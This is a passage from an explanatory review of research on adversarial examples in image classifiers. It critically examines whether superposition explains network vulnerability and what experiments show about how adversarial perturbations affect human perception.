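The first experiment does not isolate superposition, because making features rarer changes both the data and how the network stores the features. Gorton and Lewis think the change in the data should, if anything, have hidden the effect, since rarer features leave fewer ReLUs open to attack. The second experiment keeps the data the same, but it shows that training for robustness reduces superposition, not that superposition causes vulnerability.

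### Which features adversarial training removes

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* used the same kind of network to find out which features adversarial training discards. Of the 100 features, 30 were designed to be robust and 70 to be non-robust. At four levels of sparsity, with each feature absent between 78% and 90% of the time, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features. At the two highest levels, the ordinary network dropped none.

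This result is weaker evidence than it appears for a link between superposition and the account of Ilyas and colleagues, because the experiment defined non-robust features by their size. Their values were multiplied by 0.2, and those of the robust features by 6. The attacker could change the input by a tenth of its average length. When features are absent 90% of the time, that change is roughly 1, about five times the largest value a non-robust feature could take, so it could swamp any of them. Dropping a non-robust feature also added only 1/900 as much squared error as dropping a robust one. It would therefore have been surprising if adversarial training had kept the small features.

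The task was also to rebuild the input rather than classify it, so none of the features predicted a label. This means they were not non-robust features as Ilyas and colleagues define them, and the paper calls its version an approximation. The four sparsity levels came from a range chosen because adversarial training consistently dropped more features there. The result shows that adversarial training can reduce superposition by discarding weak features, but not that it does so in image classifiers.

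### Looking for superposition in image classifiers

Superposition is harder to measure in an image classifier because no one has a list of the classifier's features. Researchers estimate the features with a second network, called a sparse autoencoder. It learns a long list of directions and is trained to rebuild each pattern of activity in a layer by adding up only a few of them.

Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet18 networks for ImageNet. One network was trained normally and the others adversarially, with Euclidean perturbation budgets of 1, 3 and 5 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale. When the autoencoders could use only 8, 16 or 32 directions at a time, they reconstructed the activity of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis infer that these networks had less superposition, and say they cannot think of another explanation.

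Adversarial training may simply make a network's activity less varied, which would make the activity easier for an autoencoder to rebuild even if superposition stayed the same. Suppose an autoencoder may use eight directions. It can perfectly rebuild a layer's activity that always lies along the same eight perpendicular directions, but it will do badly if the activity is spread over 100 perpendicular directions, although neither layer has any superposition. In real networks, Gorton and Lewis could also only compare apparent superposition at different levels of robustness. They had no way to change superposition and see whether robustness changed.

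They also found that adversarial images activated more of the autoencoder's directions. In the last stage of the network, a many-step attack raised the average number from 126 to 351. This fits the idea that an attack nudges many features at once. But an autoencoder trained on ordinary activity might use more directions to describe any unfamiliar activity.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, obtained conflicting results with a different measure. They calculate the share $p_i$ of an autoencoder's total activity that goes to each direction, and define the effective number of features as

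$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big).$$

If four directions have equal shares, $F$ is 4. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, $F$ is about 1.2. They measure superposition as $F$ divided by the number of units in the layer.

Bereska and colleagues found that the effect of adversarial training on superposition depended on the task and the network. If superposition were the main cause of vulnerability, adversarial training should consistently reduce it. On simple two-class tasks, the training up to doubled the effective number of features, while on ten-class tasks it could lower the number by up to 60%. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deep ones. Narrowing the network to a quarter of its width removed the rise. They conclude that networks become robust by adding features when they have spare capacity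 and by dropping features when they don't.

These results count against a simple link between superposition and vulnerability, but they do not refute it. The measure depends on how evenly a network uses its features, not on how much their directions overlap. A fourfold rise in the feature count shows superposition only if the new count exceeds the number of units. Bereska and colleagues caution that their counts are useful mainly for comparisons and that they have not established what causes what.

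### How correlations shape transfer

Overlap could explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks if different networks arranged their features in the same way. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this on an artificial task in which every input contains evidence for several classes and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. This let them recompute the correct label after an attack and count only the cases where the network's answer didn't match it.

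When the linear network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct label. With two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. Adding dimensions improved accuracy under attack, but it still fell as the number of classes grew.

The best attack from a source class $s$ to a target class $t$ changes the evidence for class $i$ in proportion to

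$$v_i^{\top}(v_t-v_s).$$

Suppose that in a two-dimensional layer class 1 points right, class 2 points up, and class 3 points diagonally down and to the right. An attack from class 1 to class 2 then lowers the evidence for class 1 by one unit, raises it for class 2 by one unit, and lowers it for class 3 by 1.4 units. The largest change is to a class that seems unrelated to the attack. If class 3 pointed diagonally up and to the right instead, its evidence would not change.

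Gradient attacks closely matched this formula, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97. But the formula gives the gradient of a linear network whether or not its features overlap, so the match does not show that superposition causes the vulnerability. The absence of adversarial examples in networks with enough dimensions is better evidence that it does.

Stevinson and colleagues then varied which features tended to occur together and compared networks trained from different random starting weights. When features occurred independently, each network arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When features came in pairs, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a ring and neighbouring classes often occurred together, the networks arranged them almost identically, apart from a rotation, and 98% transferred. A rotation does not change how much the directions overlap,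 so the same attack works. In this setting, attacks transfer because of correlations in the data, even though the error they exploit comes from the network having too few dimensions.

To see whether overlap also matters for photographs, they added a narrow layer just before the output of a vision transformer, a type of attention network. They used the overlaps to predict how much each attack would move the scores of classes other than the source and the target, then compared the predictions with the actual changes. The table gives results for CIFAR-10, with attacks limited to changing each pixel value by at most 2/255 on a 0-to-1 scale.

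| Dimensions for 10 classes | Average overlap | Correlation with predicted pattern | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The high correlation at two dimensions results partly from the design. Because only two numbers determine all ten class scores, an attack that raises the score for "car" almost inevitably changes the others in a fixed pattern.

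The last column shows that reducing the average overlap from 0.61 to 0.12 barely improved accuracy under attack. Stevinson and colleagues take this as evidence that low capacity did not make the networks vulnerable. The result also suggests that overlap between the class directions was not the main cause, since the network with the least overlap was still wrong on 86% of attacked images. Features in earlier layers may overlap too, but this experiment did not control that overlap.

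Stevinson and colleagues themselves call superposition sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability. The 100-cluster example shows that it is not necessary, because the summed classifier is fragile even though the cluster centres do not overlap.

### Larger models

A larger network has more dimensions, but it may also have more features to store. Stevinson and colleagues therefore conjecture that superposition remains a source of vulnerability in large models. As a first check, they used sparse autoencoders with 49,152 directions on a 768-dimensional layer of CLIP, a widely used model that links images to text. They compared the directions that 10,000 images activated before and after an attack, and they describe the results as exploratory.

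*Signal in the Noise* (2025) examines whether manipulating one feature in a language model changes how the model expresses another feature that overlaps with it but is unrelated in meaning. This would test a central part of the mechanism in a large network, but it would not show that small perturbations of photographs work the same way.

### Overlap and the relabelled images

Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition also explains why networks can learn from mislabelled adversarial images. They propose that the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features, but did not test this.

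Interference alone does not seem to be enough. Suppose the features overlapping with "cat" in one network include wheels, bricks and violin strings. An attack could fool that network, and any other with the same arrangement of features, by adding a trace of each to a picture of a dog. But a new network trained on such pictures, labelled "cat", would learn only that faint wheels and bricks mean "cat", which would not help it recognise real cats.

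A perturbation that exploits superposition can also contain real evidence of cats. In the example with 100 overlapping features, half the effect of the best attack comes from raising the target feature itself. Some of the overlapping features may also be evidence for the target. Stevinson and colleagues found that networks place "cat" closer to "dog" than to less similar classes, apparently because cats and dogs share visual features. But in both cases the predictive pattern explains the learning, as Ilyas and colleagues argued, and superposition explains only why the attack is stronger than that pattern alone would make it.

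The account therefore combines both sides of the dispute. Wheels and bricks are real features of the data, but it is an error when their traces add up to a reading of "cat". The data determine which features are worth storing, how rare they are and which occur together, while the network's width and training determine how much they overlap. The result resembles Goh's mixtures of a useful part and a fragile part, except that the fragile part here carries information about other things in the picture.

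Researchers don't yet know how much of the vulnerability of ordinary image classifiers comes from this overlap. Bereska and colleagues propose testing this more directly by changing a network's architecture to limit superposition and measuring whether the network becomes more robust.

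## Adversarial images shown briefly to people

Adversarial images can transfer between networks because the networks share a defect or because they learned the same pattern from the data. People are a more demanding test because they did not learn to see from ImageNet or by gradient descent, and so are less likely to share a network's defects. If a perturbation made for networks also pushes people towards the attacker's chosen class, it probably contains some evidence of that class that is not specific to machine learning.

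In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues showed adversarial images to 38 people for about a fifteenth of a second each. The perturbations made people slightly more likely to choose the wrong class. Most researchers had assumed that adversarial perturbations had no effect on people, but nobody had tested this thoroughly.

### Making the images

An attacker can't compute the gradient of a brain, so Elsayed and colleagues designed their images to fool neural networks and relied on the effect transferring to people. They attacked ten convolutional networks at once, so the attack had to use weaknesses that all ten shared. They had noticed that a cat image altered to make networks classify it as a dog looked more dog-like to people as the number of attacked networks grew. They warned that this could mean either that the image was closer to fooling people or that it was becoming a real picture of a dog.

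They also put a blurring layer in front of the networks to imitate the retina. The eye sees fine detail only in about the central 5 degrees of its view, whereas a network receives every part of an image equally sharply. Without the layer, the attack might have used its limited changes on fine patterns near the edges that people could not see. The layer blurred each part of the image according to its distance from the centre, based on measurements of macaque vision and on the size and distance of the screen. Five of the ten networks had trained with this layer in place. The layer may not have mattered much, since Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues could not detect a strong, reliable benefit from adding it in later experiments (*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, 2023).

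The photographs came from ImageNet and formed three groups of two classes each: pets (cats and dogs), hazards (spiders and snakes) and vegetables (broccoli and cabbage). The attack pushed each photograph towards the other class in its group, changing each pixel value by at most 32 on the 0-to-255 scale, four times the usual research limit of 8. The changes were visible, but an unhurried viewer could generally still name the original object. Elsayed and colleagues kept only the images that fooled all ten networks.

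They then tested these images on two networks they had not used in the attack, a ResNet and an adversarially trained Inception network. The table also gives the accuracy when they turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph.

| Group and network | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, flipped perturbation | Accuracy, adversarial | Adversarial images given the target label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
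| Pets, ResNet | 99% | 93% | 8.7% | 87% |
| Pets, Inception | 99% | 95% | 6.0% | 89% |
| Hazards, ResNet | 98% | 91% | 9.4% | 85% |
| Hazards, Inception | 99% | 92% | 6.9% | 87% |
| Vegetables, ResNet | 96% | 85% | 13% | 57% |
| Vegetables, Inception | 100% | 94% | 17% | 74% |

The attack transferred well to new networks, with success rates from 57% to 89%. But this was a fairly easy test, because the ten attacked networks included other versions of the same two architectures.

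### Why the viewing time was so short

Each participant sat 61 centimetres from a screen in a dim room. They fixed their gaze on a cross for half a second to a second, then saw the picture for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions. Ten high-contrast random patterns, called masks, followed for 20 milliseconds each. The participant had just over two seconds to press one of two buttons to say whether the picture had shown, for example, a cat or a dog. Each person completed between 140 and 950 trials.

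Short viewing times make small effects measurable. People with plenty of time to look at a clear photograph of a dog almost never call it a cat, so a perturbation could weaken their impression of a dog without causing any errors. When people see the picture only briefly, they make mistakes even on unaltered photographs, and a perturbation with a slight effect can change their answer.

The researchers also wanted human vision to work more like the networks they had attacked. Signals in those networks travel only from the pixels to the answer, while higher visual areas in the brain also send signals back to lower ones. The visual cortex has many more of these feedback connections than forward ones. A short exposure followed by masks leaves less time for feedback and prevents people from moving their eyes around the picture.

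### Four kinds of picture

The experiment compared four conditions:

| Condition | What people saw | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | An unperturbed photograph from one of the two classes | To measure the errors that brief viewing causes by itself |
| Adversarial | A photograph pushed towards the other class | To test whether the perturbation adds errors |
| Flipped | The same photograph with its perturbation upside down | To check whether any disturbance of the same strength would add as many errors |
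| Third class | Some other object pushed towards one of the two classes, so that both answers were wrong | To check whether the perturbation favours a particular answer or only spoils the picture |

The flipped perturbation contains the same pixel changes as the original, but they no longer line up with the object. It led the two held-out networks to choose the target class on at most 1.5% of images.

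The third-class condition tests the direction of the effect. For example, a person sees an aeroplane but has to choose between "cat" and "dog". If the perturbation only makes the aeroplane harder to recognise, it favours neither answer, and people should choose the attacker's target half the time. The researchers used a slightly larger budget of 40 here and required the images to fool only seven of the ten networks.

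### What people answered

In the third-class condition, people chose the attacker's target significantly more often than half the time in all three groups. The bias was strongest for hazards, weaker for pets and weakest for vegetables. So the perturbations had some effect specific to the target class.

When the correct answer was available, people were significantly less accurate on adversarial images than on clean ones, and also less accurate than on images with flipped perturbations. The second difference was significant for pets and vegetables (p < 0.001) but borderline for hazards (p = 0.05), perhaps partly because only 24 people did the hazard task, compared with 35 for pets and 32 for vegetables.

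These effects are small compared with those on networks. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) points out that human accuracy fell by less than 10% between clean and adversarial images, while networks misclassified the adversarial ones with high confidence. For example, the held-out ResNet's accuracy on pets fell from 99% to 8.7%.

Response times fit the idea that the perturbation acts as evidence. In the third-class condition, people answered fastest about hazards, where the bias was strongest, and slowest about vegetables, where it was weakest. Three groups are too few to establish a pattern, but within groups, too, the bias was significant only among the quicker answers. This is what one would expect if people answered quickly when the perturbation had made them more confident.

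By contrast, people tended to answer more slowly in the adversarial condition than in the clean or flipped conditions, although only two of these comparisons were statistically significant. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that the choice was harder because a perturbed cat contains evidence for both available answers, while a perturbed aeroplane contains evidence for only one. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

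### From shifted answers to shared sensitivity

Elsayed and colleagues conclude that the perturbations change features that human vision also uses to recognise objects. The third-class condition is the best evidence for this, because a general loss of quality would not favour the attacker's target. The researchers also noticed that the attack broke up the edges of objects, strengthened other edges, altered textures and used dark areas, where a small change in brightness is easier to see. These changes could matter to people, but the researchers did not run controlled tests to find out which of them shifted people's answers.

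The effect on people also makes it less likely that the ten networks share this weakness only because of a defect in their training. This supports the view that perturbations which transfer well contain real evidence of the target class.

These results do not show that people use non-robust features in the usual sense. With a budget of 32 out of 255 brightness levels, the attack could have changed edges and textures that would count as robust features at the usual budget of 8. People rely on edges and textures, so their response to these larger perturbations is little evidence that they also use the faint patterns that fool networks at the smaller budget.

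A large perturbation can also hide parts of the original object or draw parts of a new one. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) found that some perturbations contain an inverted copy of the object's features, which lowers their contrast. Others add features of another class, which can lead both people and networks to the wrong answer. Untargeted attacks more often hid features, while targeted attacks, the type that Elsayed and colleagues used, more often added them.

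If the attack adds parts of a dog to a picture of a cat, people who answer "dog" are responding to something in the picture. Elsayed and colleagues reply that the true class did not change, because people with unlimited time still generally gave the original answer. That is a reasonable standard for the picture as a whole, but a picture can be recognisable as a cat and still contain a few visible dog-like details, which a hurried viewer might notice first.

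The flipped condition does not fully control for the possibility that the perturbation causes errors by hiding parts of the image. A perturbation that hides a cat's face has to cover the face. When the researchers turned it upside down, it might have covered the carpet instead. Adversarial images could then cause more errors than flipped ones even if the perturbation added no evidence of a dog.

The two-button task adds to this problem because people can't report that they saw something else, or nothing recognisable. If a perturbation made an extra 13% of the pictures unrecognisable and people guessed on those, their error rate would rise by 6.5 percentage points without anyone having seen the attacker's target. Guessing could explain much of the increase in errors when the correct answer was available, but it cannot explain the third-class result, because guesses there would split evenly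 between the two answers.

One reviewer of the paper by Elsayed and colleagues asked whether people might have pressed the wrong button, since the assignment of classes to buttons varied between sessions. Such slips would add errors to every condition, so they would not explain why adversarial images caused more errors than flipped ones. Another reviewer pointed out that cats and dogs look similar at a glance. This was also true in the clean and flipped conditions, so it does not explain the difference either, but it leaves open whether people could mistake a briefly shown perturbed cat for a less similar object, such as a lorry.

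### The same data in 2023

Veerabadran and colleagues, a team that included most of the original researchers, reported the brief-viewing experiment again as the first of several in their paper. They state that it first appeared in the 2018 paper, and it had the same 38 participants, three groups and viewing times. This is a new analysis of old data, so it should not count as a replication. No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment with the same kind of perturbation.

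In the new analysis, people's error rate was higher with adversarial perturbations than with flipped ones, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 9 percentage points for the difference in means. The standardised effect size, Cohen's *d*, was 0.66, which means that the two averages differed by about two-thirds of the typical spread between participants. The analysis apparently treated each person's results on each group of pictures as a separate measurement, giving 91 measurements from only 38 people, so the true uncertainty may be somewhat larger.

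Veerabadran and colleagues name three weaknesses of the experiment: the two-choice answers, the unusually large perturbations, and the possibility that the perturbations covered parts of the object that people needed to see. To examine the third, they gave 50 people recruited online the cat-and-dog task with no time limit. They misclassified 13.5% of the adversarial images and 8.9% of the flipped ones, a statistically significant difference with an effect size of 0.45.

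Unlimited time should have removed most errors that came only from hurried viewing, so Veerabadran and colleagues accept that hiding may account for part of the original effect. The 4.6-point difference is even within the range they estimated for brief viewing, though the two figures are hard to compare because the participants, screens and mix of pictures differed. Their other experiments avoid some of these problems by using smaller perturbations and asking people to compare two versions of a picture without time pressure.

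### Does feedback protect unhurried viewers?

Elsayed and colleagues had believed that the effect mostly disappeared with longer viewing. Their slides about the experiment show a perturbed image of a spider that four out of six people called a snake after a brief look. They later emailed the picture to 13 participants, who could look at it for as long as they liked, and none called it a snake. But this is a single picture, chosen because it had worked well. Another of their images, a cat altered to look like a dog, had a strong effect even after long viewing, although the cat's whiskers and the original outline of its head were still visible.

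They offered two explanations for why unhurried people seemed to resist the perturbations. Feedback in the brain may make human vision more robust, perhaps by checking a first impression against the picture's details. If so, adding similar connections might make networks more robust too. Alternatively, unhurried people may be just as vulnerable, but to different perturbations. An attack made for networks without feedback may fail to transfer to a brain that is using it, just as attacks often fail to transfer between very different networks.

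The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because it did not vary viewing time systematically and a longer look also lets people move their eyes and gather more information. The perturbation may also still influence people who make no errors. Elsayed and colleagues chose brief viewing because people with more time are too accurate for small influences to show up as errors.

Brain recordings confirm that masks disrupt feedback, the information that returns from higher visual areas to lower ones. *Beyond core object recognition* (2019) describes this disruption and links such feedback to recognising partly hidden objects. According to *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* (2025), recurrent activity, which includes feedback, shifts an object-selective part of the brain from representing intermediate features to representing more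 complex ones. People who see an image only briefly may therefore rely more on simpler features, possibly including the edges and textures that the attack changed.

But brief viewing does not remove feedback altogether. *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions* (2014) describes an experiment by Boehler and colleagues on masked images. When people recognised an image correctly, apparent feedback reached the first visual area of the cortex 100 to 120 milliseconds after the image appeared. The feedback started only about 27 milliseconds after that area's first response, which puts the first response at about 73 milliseconds. Elsayed and colleagues began their masks 63 milliseconds after the picture appeared, so signals from the masks would have reached the same area at about 136 milliseconds. Some feedback about the picture could have arrived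 by then.

Mohsenzadeh, Qin and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Rapid serial visual presentation reveals dynamics of feedforward and feedback processes*, also found that some of this activity remains when pictures are shown quickly. At faster rates, the first forward wave of activity ended sooner, but information about the object's category peaked later. They attribute the delay to recurrent processing, which takes time. People in the brief-viewing experiment therefore probably used some feedback, but less than usual.

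None of these recordings involved adversarial images, but *Dissociable Neural Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Images in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2021) reports brain scans of three people who viewed them, one of them a member of the research team. The researchers altered 40 photographs so that AlexNet mislabelled each one. In all five visual areas they examined, the pattern of similarities among responses to the altered pictures resembled the pattern for the originals. This is consistent with how easily people recognised the altered pictures.

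The scans do not show whether feedback was responsible, because they are too slow to separate the first forward wave of activity from the feedback that follows it. People also saw each picture for two seconds. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements probably combine the two kinds of activity. They also made the perturbations for a single network, so there was little reason to expect them to transfer to people.

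A more direct test is to vary the viewing time. *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* (2023) did this in a separate study, in which people saw each picture for up to 800 milliseconds and chose from nine answers. Most of the perturbations came from adversarially trained networks. They had a Euclidean length of 20 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, or about 13 brightness levels per pixel value if spread evenly. These perturbations disrupted people's answers at about the same rate at 200 and 800 milliseconds, and shorter viewing times increased the rate only modestly or not at all.

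The result counts against feedback as a general defence against adversarial images, since the extra time should have helped people if feedback protected them. It leaves open whether feedback helps against perturbations made for ordinary networks, because adversarially trained networks rely more on features that people can see, and their perturbations may change a picture in ways that a second look confirms. One test would be to attack networks that have feedback connections and see whether those perturbations fool people who have time to look.

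## Adversarial images shown to people without a time limit

People rarely mislabel an altered photograph when they have no time limit, so researchers need a more sensitive test than asking them to name what they see. Some have asked people to guess a network's answer, and others have asked which of two altered copies of a photograph looks more like a dog. Perturbations made with adversarially trained networks, however, are strong enough to change how people label the image.

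### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, ran eight online experiments, most with about 200 people. Five used fooling images, which are patterns that show no familiar object but that a network confidently labels as one. AlexNet, for example, labelled a round golden blob "bagel". The researchers told people that a machine had named each picture, sometimes in surprising ways, and asked them to guess the name. In one experiment they only asked "What is this?"

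The average agreement in the table comes from a reanalysis by Dujmović and colleagues.

| Images | Choice | People who beat chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling patterns | Machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling patterns | Machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling patterns | 48 labels, guess the machine's | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
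| Fooling patterns | 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Patterns like television static | Eight images to match to a label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | Nine other digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small noisy patch | Machine's label or a random one | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| 3D objects with an altered texture | Machine's label or a random one | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

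Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many people matched the machine more often than chance, which makes the agreement look stronger than it was. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, someone guessing at random matches the machine once on average. A person who matched it twice and differed from it 46 times therefore counted as agreeing, as did half of those with exactly one match. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that about 45% of people choosing labels blindfolded would count as agreeing by this measure. None of the 335 people who chose from 48 labels matched the machine on 24 or more pictures.

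Average agreement was still nearly five times chance, so people detected something in the images. Much of the agreement came from a few images, such as the fooling image for "chain-link fence", which looks like a chain-link fence. On 21 of the 48 images, agreement was at or below chance.

### How the options change the result

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using a colour or a shape to rule out unlikely labels, so they showed ten of the fooling images with four possible answers each. When the three wrong answers came at random from the 48 labels, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. When the wrong answers shared a visible feature with the image, the figure fell to 28.5%. For example, the network labelled an image with a bright orange curve as a volcano, and the wrong answers were a lighter, a missile and a table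 lamp.

Because the researchers picked these alternatives by eye, some may have fitted the image better than the network's label. But the network's 1,000 labels included the same three alternatives, and it still classified the image as "volcano" with more than 99% confidence, so whatever produced that confidence was not enough to make people choose the same label.

People's agreement with the network also depended on which image they saw. Each class had five fooling images, and a separate group of people picked the ones most and least like the class. Agreement was well above chance for the images most like the class and below chance for those least like it, although the network was equally confident about both. Dujmović and colleagues also made new static-like images to fool AlexNet or a ResNet-18, and agreement on these was no better than chance.

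### Resembling an object and appearing to be one

A person can guess that a machine would call a golden blob a bagel without seeing a bagel in it. The "What is this?" experiment was meant to address this problem, and its result was almost identical to that of the version in which people guessed the machine's label. But people still had to pick one of 48 labels and could not answer "nothing", so they may have chosen the nearest label without recognising an object.

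Zhou and Firestone accept that people probably did not recognise most of the images spontaneously. They compare the images to a cloud that looks like a dog but doesn't appear to be a real dog. A standard classifier's output can't show that difference, because the classifier has to assign a label from its list. The label "bagel" may therefore mean only that "bagel" fits the image better than the other labels, although this doesn't explain the classifier's high confidence.

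They also propose the "knowable noise" conjecture, about attacks that make visible changes, transfer between systems and keep working when the image is rotated or resized. They expect that if such an attack fools a system that recognises ordinary pictures as well as people do, people will find that the attack's images resemble the target class.

Dujmović and colleagues tested something close to this with 20 images that fooled at least nine of ten networks. People chose the networks' answer more often than chance when the other options were random, but less often than chance when the other options shared visible features with the image. This result counts against the conjecture but doesn't refute it, because some of the ten networks, such as AlexNet, are much worse than people at recognising ordinary pictures.

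These experiments provide little evidence about whether people respond to the faint perturbations at the centre of the dispute. Fooling images are not slightly altered photographs, and the attack on the digits changed up to 14% of the pixels. Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could see a gibbon in a well-known picture of a panda with tiny changes to every pixel, and suggested that the limits of the eye, or even of the screen, might prevent it. Dujmović and colleagues reply that eyesight can't be the main reason people and networks differ, because networks also make mistakes after changes in colour or pose that people see and ignore.

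### Choosing between two altered copies

Veerabadran and colleagues tested faint perturbations on people without a time limit. They put two altered copies of the same photograph side by side and asked, for example, "Which image looks more cat-like?" Both copies stayed on the screen until the person chose. Since the two show the same object, the object gives no reason to prefer either one, and even a slight influence from the perturbations should show up over many choices.

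The attacks targeted six networks at once and changed each pixel value by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 brightness levels out of 255. People took part on their own computers, so the perturbations also had to work after random rotation, shrinking and shifting. This requirement may have excluded some of the finest patterns that ordinary attacks use. Each person made 96 choices, plus eight easy ones to check that they were paying attention.

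In Experiment 2, 389 people saw photographs that already belonged to the class they were asked about. One copy of a cat picture was altered to look more like a cat to the networks, and the other to look less like one. The question is natural for such photographs, but people's answers could depend on picture quality. If one perturbation sharpened the cat and the other blurred it, people would choose the sharper copy without noticing anything specific to cats.

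In Experiment 3, 396 people saw photographs of things other than cats. An attack pushed one copy of each photograph towards "cat", while the other copy carried the same perturbation flipped from left to right. The two perturbations therefore had the same strength and patterns, but they might not have been equally visible, because only the unflipped one lined up with the objects in the picture. A further test found that the copies with the unflipped perturbation did look more distorted, but that people had not based their choices on the distortion.

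Experiment 4 deals with this problem most directly. Its 389 participants saw two copies of a picture, such as an omelette, one pushed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". They chose the more cat-like copy in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like copy in others. A person who always preferred the clearer copy would be right about one question and wrong about the other, and score 50% overall. But asking which omelette looks more like a cat makes little sense, and people may interpret the question in different ways.

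In all three experiments, people chose the networks' favoured copy more often than chance. The 95% confidence interval for the average bias was 3 to 5 percentage points above 50% in Experiment 2 and 5 to 7 points above in the other two. The bias grew with the perturbation budget and appeared for every class tested. Even a change of two brightness levels had a statistically reliable effect.

The effect at that budget was very small. In Experiment 4, people's answers matched the perturbation on 52% of trials, compared with 85.3% for a network that the attack had not targeted. If the perturbation determined some answers and the rest were 50/50 guesses, it determined 4% of the human answers and 71% of the network's. Inattention accounts for some of the difference, but Veerabadran and colleagues think it is a minor factor.

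The researchers asked people to use their own judgement but also told them they would be compared with a machine, so some may have tried to guess the machine's answer, as in Zhou and Firestone's experiments. Even so, they could beat chance only by detecting something in the picture that indicated the right class.

The signal people detect in these images need not be a non-robust feature. An attack that pushes an image of an omelette towards "cat" also slightly changes the features people use. Goh found that such features had leaked into the relabelled training sets in the same way. Comparing images side by side makes such slight changes easier to detect. The experiments therefore show that perturbations made for ordinary networks contain a little evidence that people can use, but not that people rely on the same fragile patterns as the networks.

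### Convolutional and attention networks

People and convolutional networks might respond to the same perturbations because the networks resemble the visual cortex, which partly inspired them. The visual cortex did not inspire attention networks, so Veerabadran and colleagues repeated Experiment 4 with perturbations from each kind of network. People followed the convolutional perturbations on 51.5% of trials and the attention ones on 52.5%. Both figures were reliably above chance, but the difference between them was not statistically significant (p = 0.062).

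Experiment 5 compared convolutional and attention networks directly. Convolutional networks pushed one copy of a picture towards a class, and attention networks pushed another copy towards the same class, both with a perturbation budget of 16. The 396 participants chose the attention version as the better example of the class more often, with a confidence interval of 10 to 13 percentage points for the difference.

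The perturbations from the attention networks followed the edges in the picture more closely than those from the convolutional networks. People tended to prefer the copy whose perturbation had stronger edges, although the correlation was only 0.16. In a separate test, the attention networks relied somewhat more on shape than the convolutional ones did. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that the attention networks may therefore represent images more as people do.

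But unlike Experiment 4, this experiment didn't ask anyone a second question about the same pair, so people may have preferred pictures with more visible structure, whatever the class. The researchers ruled out differences in brightness and contrast, but edges could still produce such a preference. When the design included the second question, the attention networks' advantage was only one percentage point.

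### Do shared image statistics explain the effect?

Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks respond alike because both are sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. They argue that similarity to the brain's anatomy can't be the main reason, because two very different architectures both predicted human choices.

The experiment supports the negative half of this conclusion better than the positive half. It varied the architecture but kept the data the same, since both kinds of network learned from JFT-300M, a large Google image collection, and then from ImageNet. Both also learned to classify images by gradient descent, and any of these shared features might matter. Natural images are the most plausible candidate, because people have seen plenty of them but have not learned by gradient descent on labelled photographs. A direct test would be to train one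 architecture on images with different statistics and see whether its perturbations stopped influencing people.

Two networks with the same architecture, trained on the same photographs, can produce perturbations that affect people very differently, so shared data can't be the whole explanation.

### Perturbations from adversarially trained networks

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with three adversarially trained ones, all trained on ImageNet. They used each network to alter photographs of animals and asked 119 people to sort the altered images into nine classes, such as dog, bird and crab.

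People saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds, with no mask afterwards, but could take as long as they liked to answer. *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, a later version of the same paper, found that viewing time made little difference.

The largest perturbations in the main comparison had a Euclidean length of 30 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale. When these were generated using a network trained to resist perturbations of length 3, and the attack aimed only to cause an error, people misclassified the pictures about 90% of the time. When the attack aimed for a particular class, people chose that class 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Perturbations of the same length from the ordinary network had almost no effect, and blending in part of a real photograph of the target class within the same limit also had almost no effect.

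Budgets in different norms are hard to compare. These pictures have 150,528 pixel values, so a change of length 30, spread evenly, alters each value by about 20 brightness levels. The attacker can also concentrate the change on a quarter of the picture, which alters the values there by about 39 levels.

| Experiment | Networks attacked | Budget | Brightness levels per value | Answers that followed the attack | Chance |
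|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veerabadran and colleagues, Experiment 4 | Ordinary | Max norm 2/255 | At most 2 | 52% | 50% |
| Same, average of all budgets | Ordinary | Max norm 2/255 to 16/255 | At most 16 | About 56% | 50% |
| Gaziv and colleagues | Ordinary | Euclidean 30 | About 20 | No measurable effect | 11% |
| Same | Adversarially trained | Euclidean 30 | About 20 | 60% | 11% |

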